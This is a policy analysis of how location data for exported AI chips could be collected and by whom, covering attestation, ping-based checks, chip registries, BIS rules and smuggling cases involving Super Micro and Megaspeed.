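# Who should collect the data that shows where exported AI chips are: chip designers, deployers or resellers

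## What has to be collected, and who handles a chip after it is sold

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. The controls apply to the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, not to the graphics cards in home computers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says the controls are meant to keep a technological lead over China and restrict military uses of AI. In early 2026, Newsday reported, the Commerce Department opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved customers in China, but not its more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. A group of Democratic senators objected that the sales could still help China's military and its cyberattacks.

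The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. For many destinations, an exporter needs a BIS licence before it ships a chip. New rules in November 2026 required one for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). BIS considers these five countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. In this field, "exporter" means both the company that sends the chip abroad and anyone who later re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.

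An export licence limits where a chip may go, but it does little to show where the chip is a year later. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Smugglers exploit that gap. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual pattern, in which a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears.

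Nobody has a firm count of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI, a research group, added up the allegations and reached the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that it estimates China had imported legally or produced at home. An earlier estimate for 2024 alone, cited by AI Frontiers, centred on 100,000 chips, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a global supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*, 2026). Lawmakers from both parties rejected this explanation (Touchberry, *Huang faces bipartisan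 criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports*, 2026). The chain does have many tiers, whether or not that excuses Nvidia, and they largely determine what each company can know.

### From the designer to the data centre

The chain starts with the chip designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, which controls the chip's secret keys and its firmware, the low-level software that runs inside it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) maps the routes that Nvidia's chips take from there. Some customers buy from Nvidia directly. Others buy from server builders, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which put the chips into servers and sell the finished machines. Others buy through distributors and resellers. A handful of large firms, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, dominate distribution. They seldom deal with the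 final customer and instead supply resellers, which are far more numerous, mostly smaller, and spread around the world.

The deployer is at the far end of the supply chain. It is the company that installs and runs the chips, usually a cloud provider or data-centre operator. It may be an established cloud company, such as Google, or a neocloud, a newer provider whose main business is renting out AI chips.

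The designer knows more than anyone about the chip itself but often little about where it is. It knows which serial number goes with which key and which company first bought the chip. When it sells directly, it also knows the user, and Nvidia says it carries out checks at customer sites after shipment. When two or three other companies stand between the designer and the user, the designer depends on the information they pass back. A server builder can match each chip to a particular server and knows where it delivered that server. A distributor knows which reseller ordered the machines but may never deal with the company that will run them.

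The reseller does deal with that company. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois-based Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, is one such reseller. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that its Malaysian customers had passed screening, background checks and "know-your-customer" due diligence, which is an inquiry into who the buyer is and what it wants the goods for. Such an inquiry is useful, but it covers the company only at the time of the sale, so it cannot show that the servers are still in the same building six months later.

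Only the deployer routinely knows where the chips are, because it supplies the power, network and rack space. It also has the strongest reason to lie if it has sold the chips on. BIS holds licence applications and export filings that list quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. They also think it unfeasible to follow every chip through every transaction, because the records are held by many small firms in many jurisdictions, and a foreign firm's books are hard to reach without its government's help. Smugglers can also forge the documents.

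### What a chip can prove about itself

Attestation provides another kind of evidence, which does not depend on invoices. A chip proves its identity and what software it is running by using a secret key, a long number unique to that chip and stored inside it. A computer sends the chip a fresh random message, the chip uses the key to perform a calculation on it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the die, the piece of silicon that forms the chip. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, though a well-funded adversary might try.

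Attestation shows which chip replied but not where it is, since a chip in Shenzhen can produce as valid a signature as one in Kuala Lumpur. Ping-based location verification, also called delay-based, checks the chip's location using landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a landmark server in or near the country sends it a message and times the authenticated reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through data-centre walls.

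A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark server, but a slow reply is weak evidence of its location, because traffic may have taken a roundabout route or someone may have delayed it on purpose. A slow reply therefore leaves a wide area in which the chip might be, and AI Frontiers notes that an implausibly wide area could itself be a warning sign to regulators. Avellar and Grunewald stress that a chip cannot reply until it is installed and networked, so the timings cannot reveal a theft from a lorry or a warehouse before somebody notices that the chip is missing.

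A chip can be reported missing only if someone has a record of where it should be. A chip registry provides that record by listing each chip's identity, owner and intended location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours combining ping-based checks with a central registry for enforcement. The case for this is strong because, without a registry, a landmark server in Singapore can establish that a particular chip is nearby, but no one can tell whether it should be there. The attestation data that someone has to collect therefore consists of the signed replies, along with the timings and records needed to use them as evidence of location.

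Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location means little without context. A chip in a Singapore server might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same either way. That is correct: attestation data can help find a chip that has left its authorized site, but it cannot identify who is using a chip that has stayed there. This limit is also an advantage for privacy. Burga told AI Frontiers that the method would not reveal what a customer does with the chip, or even exactly where the chip is.

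### Seven tasks

Location verification involves at least seven pieces of work, and people who argue over who should carry "the burden" often have different pieces in mind.

| Task | What the work consists of | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Vouching for the chip's key | Confirming that a key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model and serial number | The chip designer |
| Recording the intended location | Keeping the chip registry correct through every sale and move | BIS, the designer or a third party, with reports from sellers and deployers |
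| Running the software beside the chip | Installing the program that passes messages to the chip and sends its replies out | The deployer |
| Operating the landmark servers | Hosting, securing and maintaining the servers that time the replies | The designer, a third party or BIS |
| Judging results | Deciding whether a slow or missing reply points to a fault, a delay or diversion | The landmark operator, an auditor or BIS |
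| Reporting problems | Telling BIS that a chip is not where it should be | Any party with access to the results and the registry |
| Paying and answering for failures | Bearing the cost, and the penalties if the work goes undone | Whichever party the law or a contract names |

Two of these have a natural owner. The designer has to vouch for the key, because the designer has the record of which key went into which chip. Anyone else who checks a signature relies on the designer to identify the chip that made it. This is the main reason to think a system built by the designer may give the strongest cryptographic guarantee. The software beside the chip runs on machines the deployer controls, so the deployer must install it or at least leave it alone.

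The remaining five can go to various parties, and the published proposals divide them differently. Avellar and Grunewald would have designers update the firmware and set up the landmark servers, exporters or end users start the checks at BIS's request, and BIS run a registry. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would make a single entity responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting when the chip is elsewhere, however many times it changes hands. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET would have a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The concern is reasonable, because a designer that ran the servers would be collecting evidence against its own customers.

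The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) divides the work among more parties. It asks chip companies and distributors to investigate buyers more thoroughly, and suggests that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. It also asks designers to provide a software feature that owners could use to prove their chips are not in China.

Building a system, running it and being legally answerable for it are three separate roles. Different parties fill the first two in the case of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and that covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia built it, and its customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it this way. That requirement is a supplier's condition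 on its customers, and it does not settle who must answer to the American government when a chip goes missing.

Whoever builds the system for collecting location data needs control of the chips' keys and firmware, and whoever runs its software needs access to the machines. The company held responsible for the system must be within reach of American authorities and still exist when an investigation begins. A shell company in a third country can have access to the machines but be out of reach or already dissolved, so the party best placed to run the software may be a poor one to hold responsible.

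The burden of complying with a rule may also fall on parties the rule doesn't name. Rudometkin complained to Martin that the November licence rules put honest Malaysian customers through an entirely new layer of compliance after they had already passed his company's checks. But he was ready to adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it would help those customers get approval. This suggests that sellers may accept a good deal of extra work when a sale depends on it.

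### A thousand chips for Malaysia

Suppose a US designer sells 1,000 chips to a server builder, which mounts them eight to a server and sells the 125 servers to a distributor. The distributor sells them to a reseller, which sells them to a cloud provider in Malaysia. BIS has licensed the export for that provider's data centre. The provider installs 100 of the servers, but the other 25, containing 200 chips, disappear after the resale. They may never have reached the data centre, or the provider may have taken delivery and sold them on, and the invoices would look the same in either case.

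The designer, the server builder and the distributor have all been paid, and their books balance, as do the reseller's, so their accounts would not show that any servers were missing. The BIS file lists 1,000 chips and the name of the provider, as it would if every server were running in the provider's racks. An honest cloud provider would notice at once that it was 25 servers short. If the provider is part of the scheme, however, the only company that knows has every reason not to report it.

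Ping-based checks reveal missing chips only if someone also keeps a registry of the chips that should reply. Suppose 1,000 chips should be in Malaysia, but only the 800 installed there reply promptly to a landmark server in the country. Without a registry, the operator would see 800 chips in the right place and wouldn't know that another 200 should have replied.

Proving what happened to the other 200 is harder. The designer can vouch for the keys of the 800 that replied, and their quick replies show that they are close to the landmark server. The 200 have not replied, which could have an innocent explanation. Breakdowns are unlikely to explain so many. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre where staff replaced about 0.45% a year, which in this shipment would be four or five chips a year. But the provider could say that 25 servers are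 still in their crates because the hall has no power yet, and that might well be true. A quick, authenticated reply to a landmark server in Hong Kong would prove that a chip was not in Malaysia, but a smuggler has no reason to let a stolen chip reply. In most cases somebody would have to go to the site, open the crates and check that the machines inside are the right ones and work. CSET therefore pairs its ping-based system with physical inspections to follow up leads.

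Someone also has to tell BIS when chips appear to be missing. If the designer runs the landmark servers, its staff may be the first to see that 200 chips have never replied. The provider knows whether it has a good excuse, but the designer's staff may not. The reseller knows where it sent the servers, but may have had no contact with the buyer since. Nvidia and the server builders are obvious candidates to report the loss, but according to Avellar and Grunewald, present law does not hold them responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

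## Rules in force: paper records from exporters and data centres

A seller is usually not liable for a diversion it did not know about, so its liability can depend on how the law defines knowledge. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning the facts.

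BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance explains how companies should apply this standard to a sale. It lists "red flags", facts that should make an honest seller suspicious, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who declines routine installation and maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a red flag creates a duty to inquire. If the answers do not settle the doubt, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application. If there is no red flag and no specific rule requires more, the seller may rely on what the customer says. An exporter with a plausible customer therefore has no general duty to check months later whether the servers are where the customer said they would be.

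The guidance also forbids a company to "self-blind", so it cannot escape liability by avoiding relevant information. A sales manager who told staff not to ask where the servers were going would gain no protection. It is less clear how the ban applies to attestation data. The guidance concerns information that would reach a company in the normal course of business, and a designer that has never timed its chips' replies is not obviously avoiding any. A designer that ran landmark servers and ignored 200 chips that never replied would be in a much weaker position, because its own records would contain a red flag. The knowledge standard thus gives a cautious company some reason not to collect any location data. That reason cannot be decisive, since Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence anyway, and a legal duty to collect the data would remove it.

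The same standard usually protects designers and server builders from liability after a resale. A server builder that sells to a distributor can check the distributor, and perhaps the named customer, at the time of the sale. If a reseller further down the chain later sends some of the machines elsewhere, the builder has normally seen nothing that would count as knowledge. Punishing a company for a diversion it could not see would be harsh, but the standard leaves the companies that American authorities can most easily reach with little legal reason to look past their own customer.

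### The exporter's papers, and who reads them

The law mostly requires documents from exporters. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details in the government's Automated Export System, which issues a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all consult these filings. A licensed shipment also has a licence application, a purchase order, an invoice and a statement of who will use the chips and for what. The carrier adds an air waybill or a bill of lading, and the destination warehouse may add a receiving report.

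Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could compare these papers for a random sample of chips. The auditor would check the parties, quantities and destinations against the licence, then against the carrier's tracking data and the receiving report. This could catch a careless smuggler whose invoice lists 125 servers and whose receiving report lists 100, but a careful smuggler would forge both documents. The researchers rate the method's effectiveness as low and would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. They leave out indirect sales, the usual smuggling route, because liability is hard to establish after a resale.

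BIS already has the authority to review all these documents, but it is unclear how systematically it does so. Its budget is relatively small and its technology is outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully make up the shortfall. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but labour-intensive, so they would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where something already looks wrong. They propose an online platform where companies would upload their documents and language models would do much of the checking. This would make the documents cheaper to review, though a consistent set of forgeries might still pass.

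BIS has too few inspectors to count chips itself, so it needs private companies to collect most of the location data. Its own staff can then follow up the suspicious cases. With thousands of inspectors, it would depend much less on companies' evidence.

### Resellers outside the United States

A reseller in Malaysia has to obey the EAR even if it has no American owners, staff or offices. American agencies describe this as "the law follows the goods". The controls still apply to a chip after it changes hands abroad, so a foreign company that re-exports it without a required licence breaks American law, as the original exporter would.

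Punishing that company is harder. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign firm without another government's consent, but the penalty has little effect if the firm is a shell company that has already closed. In a criminal case, the Justice Department must bring an indictment and then have the accused arrested and extradited. In either case, Avellar and Grunewald warn, investigators may need help from the reseller's government to see the reseller's books.

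American law therefore places a duty on foreign resellers that the United States often cannot enforce. Resellers that are honest or want to keep buying American chips for years will comply.

### Data centres that must keep an inventory

The Data Center Validated End User authorization, which BIS created in October 2024, goes further than sales records by placing a continuing duty on the deployer. Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) explains that it covers data centres in countries for which advanced chips need a licence. BIS approves a trusted operator in advance, and exporters can then supply it under that approval. Operators in China and other countries under a US arms embargo cannot use the programme.

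In return, a validated operator accepts duties that an ordinary buyer does not have. It must keep inventory logs and send a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Under the programme's terms, the operator may transfer chips within the same country only to another of its own authorized sites, not to another company.

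Before its first shipment, the exporter must also obtain a certificate in which the operator promises to follow the programme's rules. In a separate statement to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the operator must agree to let US officials review its sites. Under the vetting guidelines in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, applicants should also have a record of complying with export law and meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or at least a credible plan to do so.

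An inventory log is better evidence than an invoice because it lists the servers an operator says it has now. A dishonest operator can keep missing servers on the list, but the log identifies particular machines, so an inspector can disprove a false entry in an afternoon. Ping-based checks could test the entries much more often, though the programme's published terms rely on logs, reports and visits.

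It is unclear whether these duties survived BIS's November 2026 rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, says that the rule removed the Data Center Validated End User framework from the regulations. In its summary of the rule, BIS says that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up a worldwide licensing system, but does not mention the framework, which is older than the Diffusion Rule. If Gayed is right, BIS has ended the only arrangement under which deployers regularly reported what they had on site.

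### The November 2026 rule

The AI Diffusion Rule had required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Throughout, a seller still needed a licence to supply a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), this applied anywhere outside the United States. A seller to a data centre in Malaysia therefore had to find out who ultimately owned the buyer, but BIS did not enforce a licence requirement if the owner was Malaysian.

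That changed on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, but the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

This rule introduced licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the seller reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) specifies that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must submit the report. Gayed says the reports are monthly and that the first was due on 1 December.

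The exception makes sense for enforcement, because American courts can reach an American parent company's assets and managers. Under the exception, BIS relies on reports instead of approving each sale to these buyers. The seller writes the report, but only the buyer is likely to know where the chips are later.

Commerce has also tried to enlist foreign governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Malaysia first told its data centres to comply, on 18 November, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on non-US investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This is a problem for BIS because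 the licence requirement exempts qualifying American buyers and applies to other buyers. If a Malaysian or Chinese-owned company diverts chips, American investigators may need help from a government that objects to the rule.

#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The other main part of the rule is about who uses the chips. In 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from renting computing power to customers in places where the chips themselves would need a licence. For example, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia that ran on chips the company could not buy.

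The new control requires a licence when a seller knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It applies wherever the data centre is. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of a faster chip. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

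Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators to consider whether their sites count as linked and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. An operator might stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across unlinked sites.

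The seller is judged on what it knew at the time of the transaction, but the data centre's duty continues after that. If the data centre starts with local customers and later rents enough capacity to a Chinese company to pass the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for that change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

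The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. An exporter can no longer just take its buyer's word and has to look into the buyer's ownership even without a red flag. A data centre has to look into its tenants' ownership and track how much computing power it gives them. These checks can reveal a Chinese parent company, but they do not involve counting chips.

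#### No mention of location data

In its summary of the rule, BIS describes licences, reports and due diligence but does not mention attestation or any technical check on where a chip is. BIS could still require either in a particular case, because a summary leaves out details and BIS can attach conditions to individual licences.

An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, sets detailed licence conditions for the sale of certain chips to China. It limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The company receiving the chips must screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorized remote access. A third-party laboratory must also test shipments before they leave the country, but this test does not show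 where the chips go after export.

BIS could also require location evidence as a licence condition. Avellar and Grunewald list exporters among the parties that could carry out verification, either voluntarily or because BIS made it a condition of the export. A licence for Malaysia could require the exporter to arrange ping-based checks and send BIS the results. The exporter would then need the deployer to promise to run the software and the designer to help with the keys. The Chip Security Act, which would create a general duty to verify location, is still a proposal, and Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is a term of business between companies.

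### The thousand chips under these rules

In the Malaysian example, 25 servers containing 200 chips disappeared after the resale. The cloud provider is a Malaysian company, so the shipment needed a licence under the November rule. If the reseller sent the servers to Shenzhen, it re-exported them without a licence and broke American law. If the provider took delivery and sold them to another Malaysian company, it probably broke the law too, because the rule covers transfers within Malaysia. BIS can penalize either company, but first it has to discover the loss and work out which was responsible.

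The designer, the server builder and the distributor are in a safer position. If the reseller had asked the distributor to deliver 100 servers to the data centre and 25 to a freight warehouse across town, the distributor should have asked why. If it shipped them without asking, BIS could argue that it knew of the diversion. But if the reseller gave one delivery address and moved the 25 servers a week later, the distributor would have seen nothing unusual. Neither the licence nor the export filing would by itself lead any of the three companies to check again.

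A validated data centre would have to account for the servers in its next semi-annual report, if the programme still exists. If the operator honestly listed 100 servers, BIS could compare that with the 125 on the exporter's papers and discover the loss within about six months. A dishonest operator would list all 125, which could hide the loss unless an inspector came.

Suppose the buyer is the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company. The shipment needs no licence, and the seller reports delivering 1,000 chips. Then 200 of them, installed in 25 servers, are stolen from the loading bay. The American parent has good commercial reasons to investigate and may well call the police, but BIS will not learn of the theft from the seller's report, which remains an accurate record of the sale.

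If the 800 chips that did arrive are H100s and the provider rents all of them to a Chinese company, the customer has access to about 12.7 million TPP, and the provider needs a licence. If the provider rents out only 750, the total is about 11.9 million, and it doesn't need a licence unless the customer also uses linked sites. A landmark server in Malaysia would get the same quick replies in both cases, so those replies would not show whether a licence is needed.

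## When sellers and cloud providers vouch for the chips: Super Micro, Megaspeed and reseller cases

There is a good case for making resellers and deployers account for the chips. A reseller knows who bought the servers and where the carrier delivered them, and a deployer can count the servers in its own data hall. Neither needs new firmware or a landmark server. Companies already keep most of the records for invoicing, warranty claims and insurance.

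Resellers also risk losing access to future chips, because their suppliers can refuse to sell to them. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that Nvidia had blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

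This works if the company wants the truth known, but much less well if the company or someone senior there profits from the diversion. American prosecutors say this has happened on a large scale.

### Super Micro

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send American servers to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw as a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of an American server builder, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as a general manager in its Taiwan office. The third man, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside broker. The server builder is Super Micro, which said it was not a defendant, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.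 Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the court papers, order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro delivered the servers to Company-1, often through Taiwan, and Company-1 then used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice does not allege that all of them were diverted, but it says at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

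Super Micro had a compliance team to prevent this. According to the indictment, the conspirators gave the team false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. They also allegedly used mislabeled equipment to try to satisfy the company's auditors and, later, Commerce Department inspectors.

If the allegations are true, Liaw, Chang and the executives at Company-1 knew about the diversion. They all had a reason to keep quiet, since prosecutors say the purpose was to drive sales. The compliance staff were responsible for detecting diversion, but their information came from documents that the alleged conspirators had prepared. A law requiring "the server builder" to report diversion would in practice have placed the duty on the compliance staff, who might have reported in good faith that everything was in order.

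#### A label and a signed reply

Anyone who can read the serial number on a sticker can copy it. When an inspector checks a sticker against a list, the numbers will match even if someone printed the sticker from that list.

Nobody can copy a signed reply in this way, because producing one requires the chip's secret key, which is not on the label or in the shipping papers. Each check also uses a fresh message, so recordings of earlier replies don't help. The chip that holds the key has to be switched on and working to reply.

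The genuine chip might still be somewhere else. A box in Malaysia could relay the inspector's message over the internet to a chip in Shenzhen and send back the answer. Timing the reply can expose this, because the relay adds a delay that a chip in the same room would not have. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip would add at least 25 milliseconds.

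Attestation data would probably have exposed the alleged scheme, mainly because the missing servers would never have replied. A week or two of silence would have meant little, since Company-1 was supposedly keeping servers in a warehouse, where genuine ones would not have replied either. But the manufacturer carried out one of its audits in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone. Few companies leave that much hardware in boxes for a summer while newer chips come onto the market, so the silence would have been suspicious by then. The auditors could have picked some machines at random, had them switched on and requested a signed reply from each.

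Avellar and Grunewald draw a more modest lesson from the case, recommending that inspectors check the credentials of the people who receive them, test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering. These checks are sensible and could start immediately, but a working server could still be the wrong one, and a signed reply from the chip would show which chip was inside.

### Megaspeed

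On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked the Super Micro case to the cloud provider Megaspeed in a superseding indictment (an updated version of the charges), which added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao used his companies as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Shao and Chang remain fugitives. Oreskovic writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. All three defendants are individuals, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement.

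Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore and its main data centres in Malaysia. It was one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region, though it mostly bought indirectly. Nvidia typically sold its chips to server makers, which sold finished machines to Megaspeed (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Bloomberg's analysis of customs records put Megaspeed's purchases at $4.6 billion or more, for roughly 136,000 chips. *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a newsletter post very hostile to the company, repeats these figures.

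Some warning signs were visible without Megaspeed's cooperation. US officials noticed that the volume of its imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware. A customs officer could have found this mismatch by comparing the two figures. Megaspeed's purchases were also worth many thousands of times its cash on hand, and it did not explain where the money came from, Thairath Online reported. Neither fact proves diversion, since a fast-growing company may borrow heavily and order chips before its data centres are ready.

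#### The checks

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in May 2024, and a year later it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026).

Nvidia also sent its own compliance staff. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let them inspect some boxes at a site, and that Nvidia had therefore stopped supplying Megaspeed in July 2025. Other accounts date the decision to June or October.

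Five weeks before that hearing, Huang had sounded much more certain. *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) reproduces an interview in which he said that Nvidia had looked at all the chips Megaspeed had deployed and "counted every one". The two statements are compatible if he meant only the chips Megaspeed had installed. But chips in closed boxes are the easiest to ship elsewhere, so a count that leaves them out cannot rule out diversion.

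Nvidia's decision did not immediately stop the supply. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Some of these chips may have been in machines that server builders had sold before the cut-off. Any others were sold by companies that kept supplying a customer Nvidia had rejected. A chip designer can refuse to supply a deployer, but this achieves little if server builders and resellers keep selling to it.

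BIS finally put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. American suppliers now need a licence to sell anything to Megaspeed, and BIS will normally refuse it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that listed companies also struggle to get updates for equipment they already run. That might make it harder to install location software on Megaspeed's remaining chips, unless BIS makes an exception.

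#### Alleged, found and unproven

The BIS rule that blacklisted Megaspeed refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Prosecutors allege that servers went to China on Megaspeed's behalf, but no court has ruled on this. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reported that the American and Singaporean investigations were both still open in late November. Megaspeed denied the earlier allegations. In his prepared *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

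According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, a 2025 New York Times investigation examined about $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors that Megaspeed had allegedly either made available to Chinese firms or re-exported to China. Shipping the chips to China without a licence was illegal, but renting them out from a data centre in Malaysia was generally legal before November 2026.

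Ping-based checks could have shown whether the chips were being rented out in Malaysia or were in Shenzhen, because only chips in Malaysia would have replied promptly to a landmark server there. Prompt replies from 136,000 chips would have largely cleared Megaspeed of smuggling. If 30,000 chips had never replied, investigators could have taken a list of their serial numbers to the site and asked Megaspeed to open the boxes. Instead, two and a half years passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting.

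Megaspeed had the decisive information, because it controlled the buildings and the boxes. It could also refuse an inspection, which looks suspicious but may do it less harm than a bad result. Nvidia knew less, and it stood to lose a large customer. It did drop Megaspeed, which counts in its favour, but by every account only after the government had asked for its sales records, so it is impossible to tell whether Nvidia would have done the same without that pressure.

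### The $160 million ring

The firmest evidence of diversion comes from a smaller case in Texas, because two of the defendants, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

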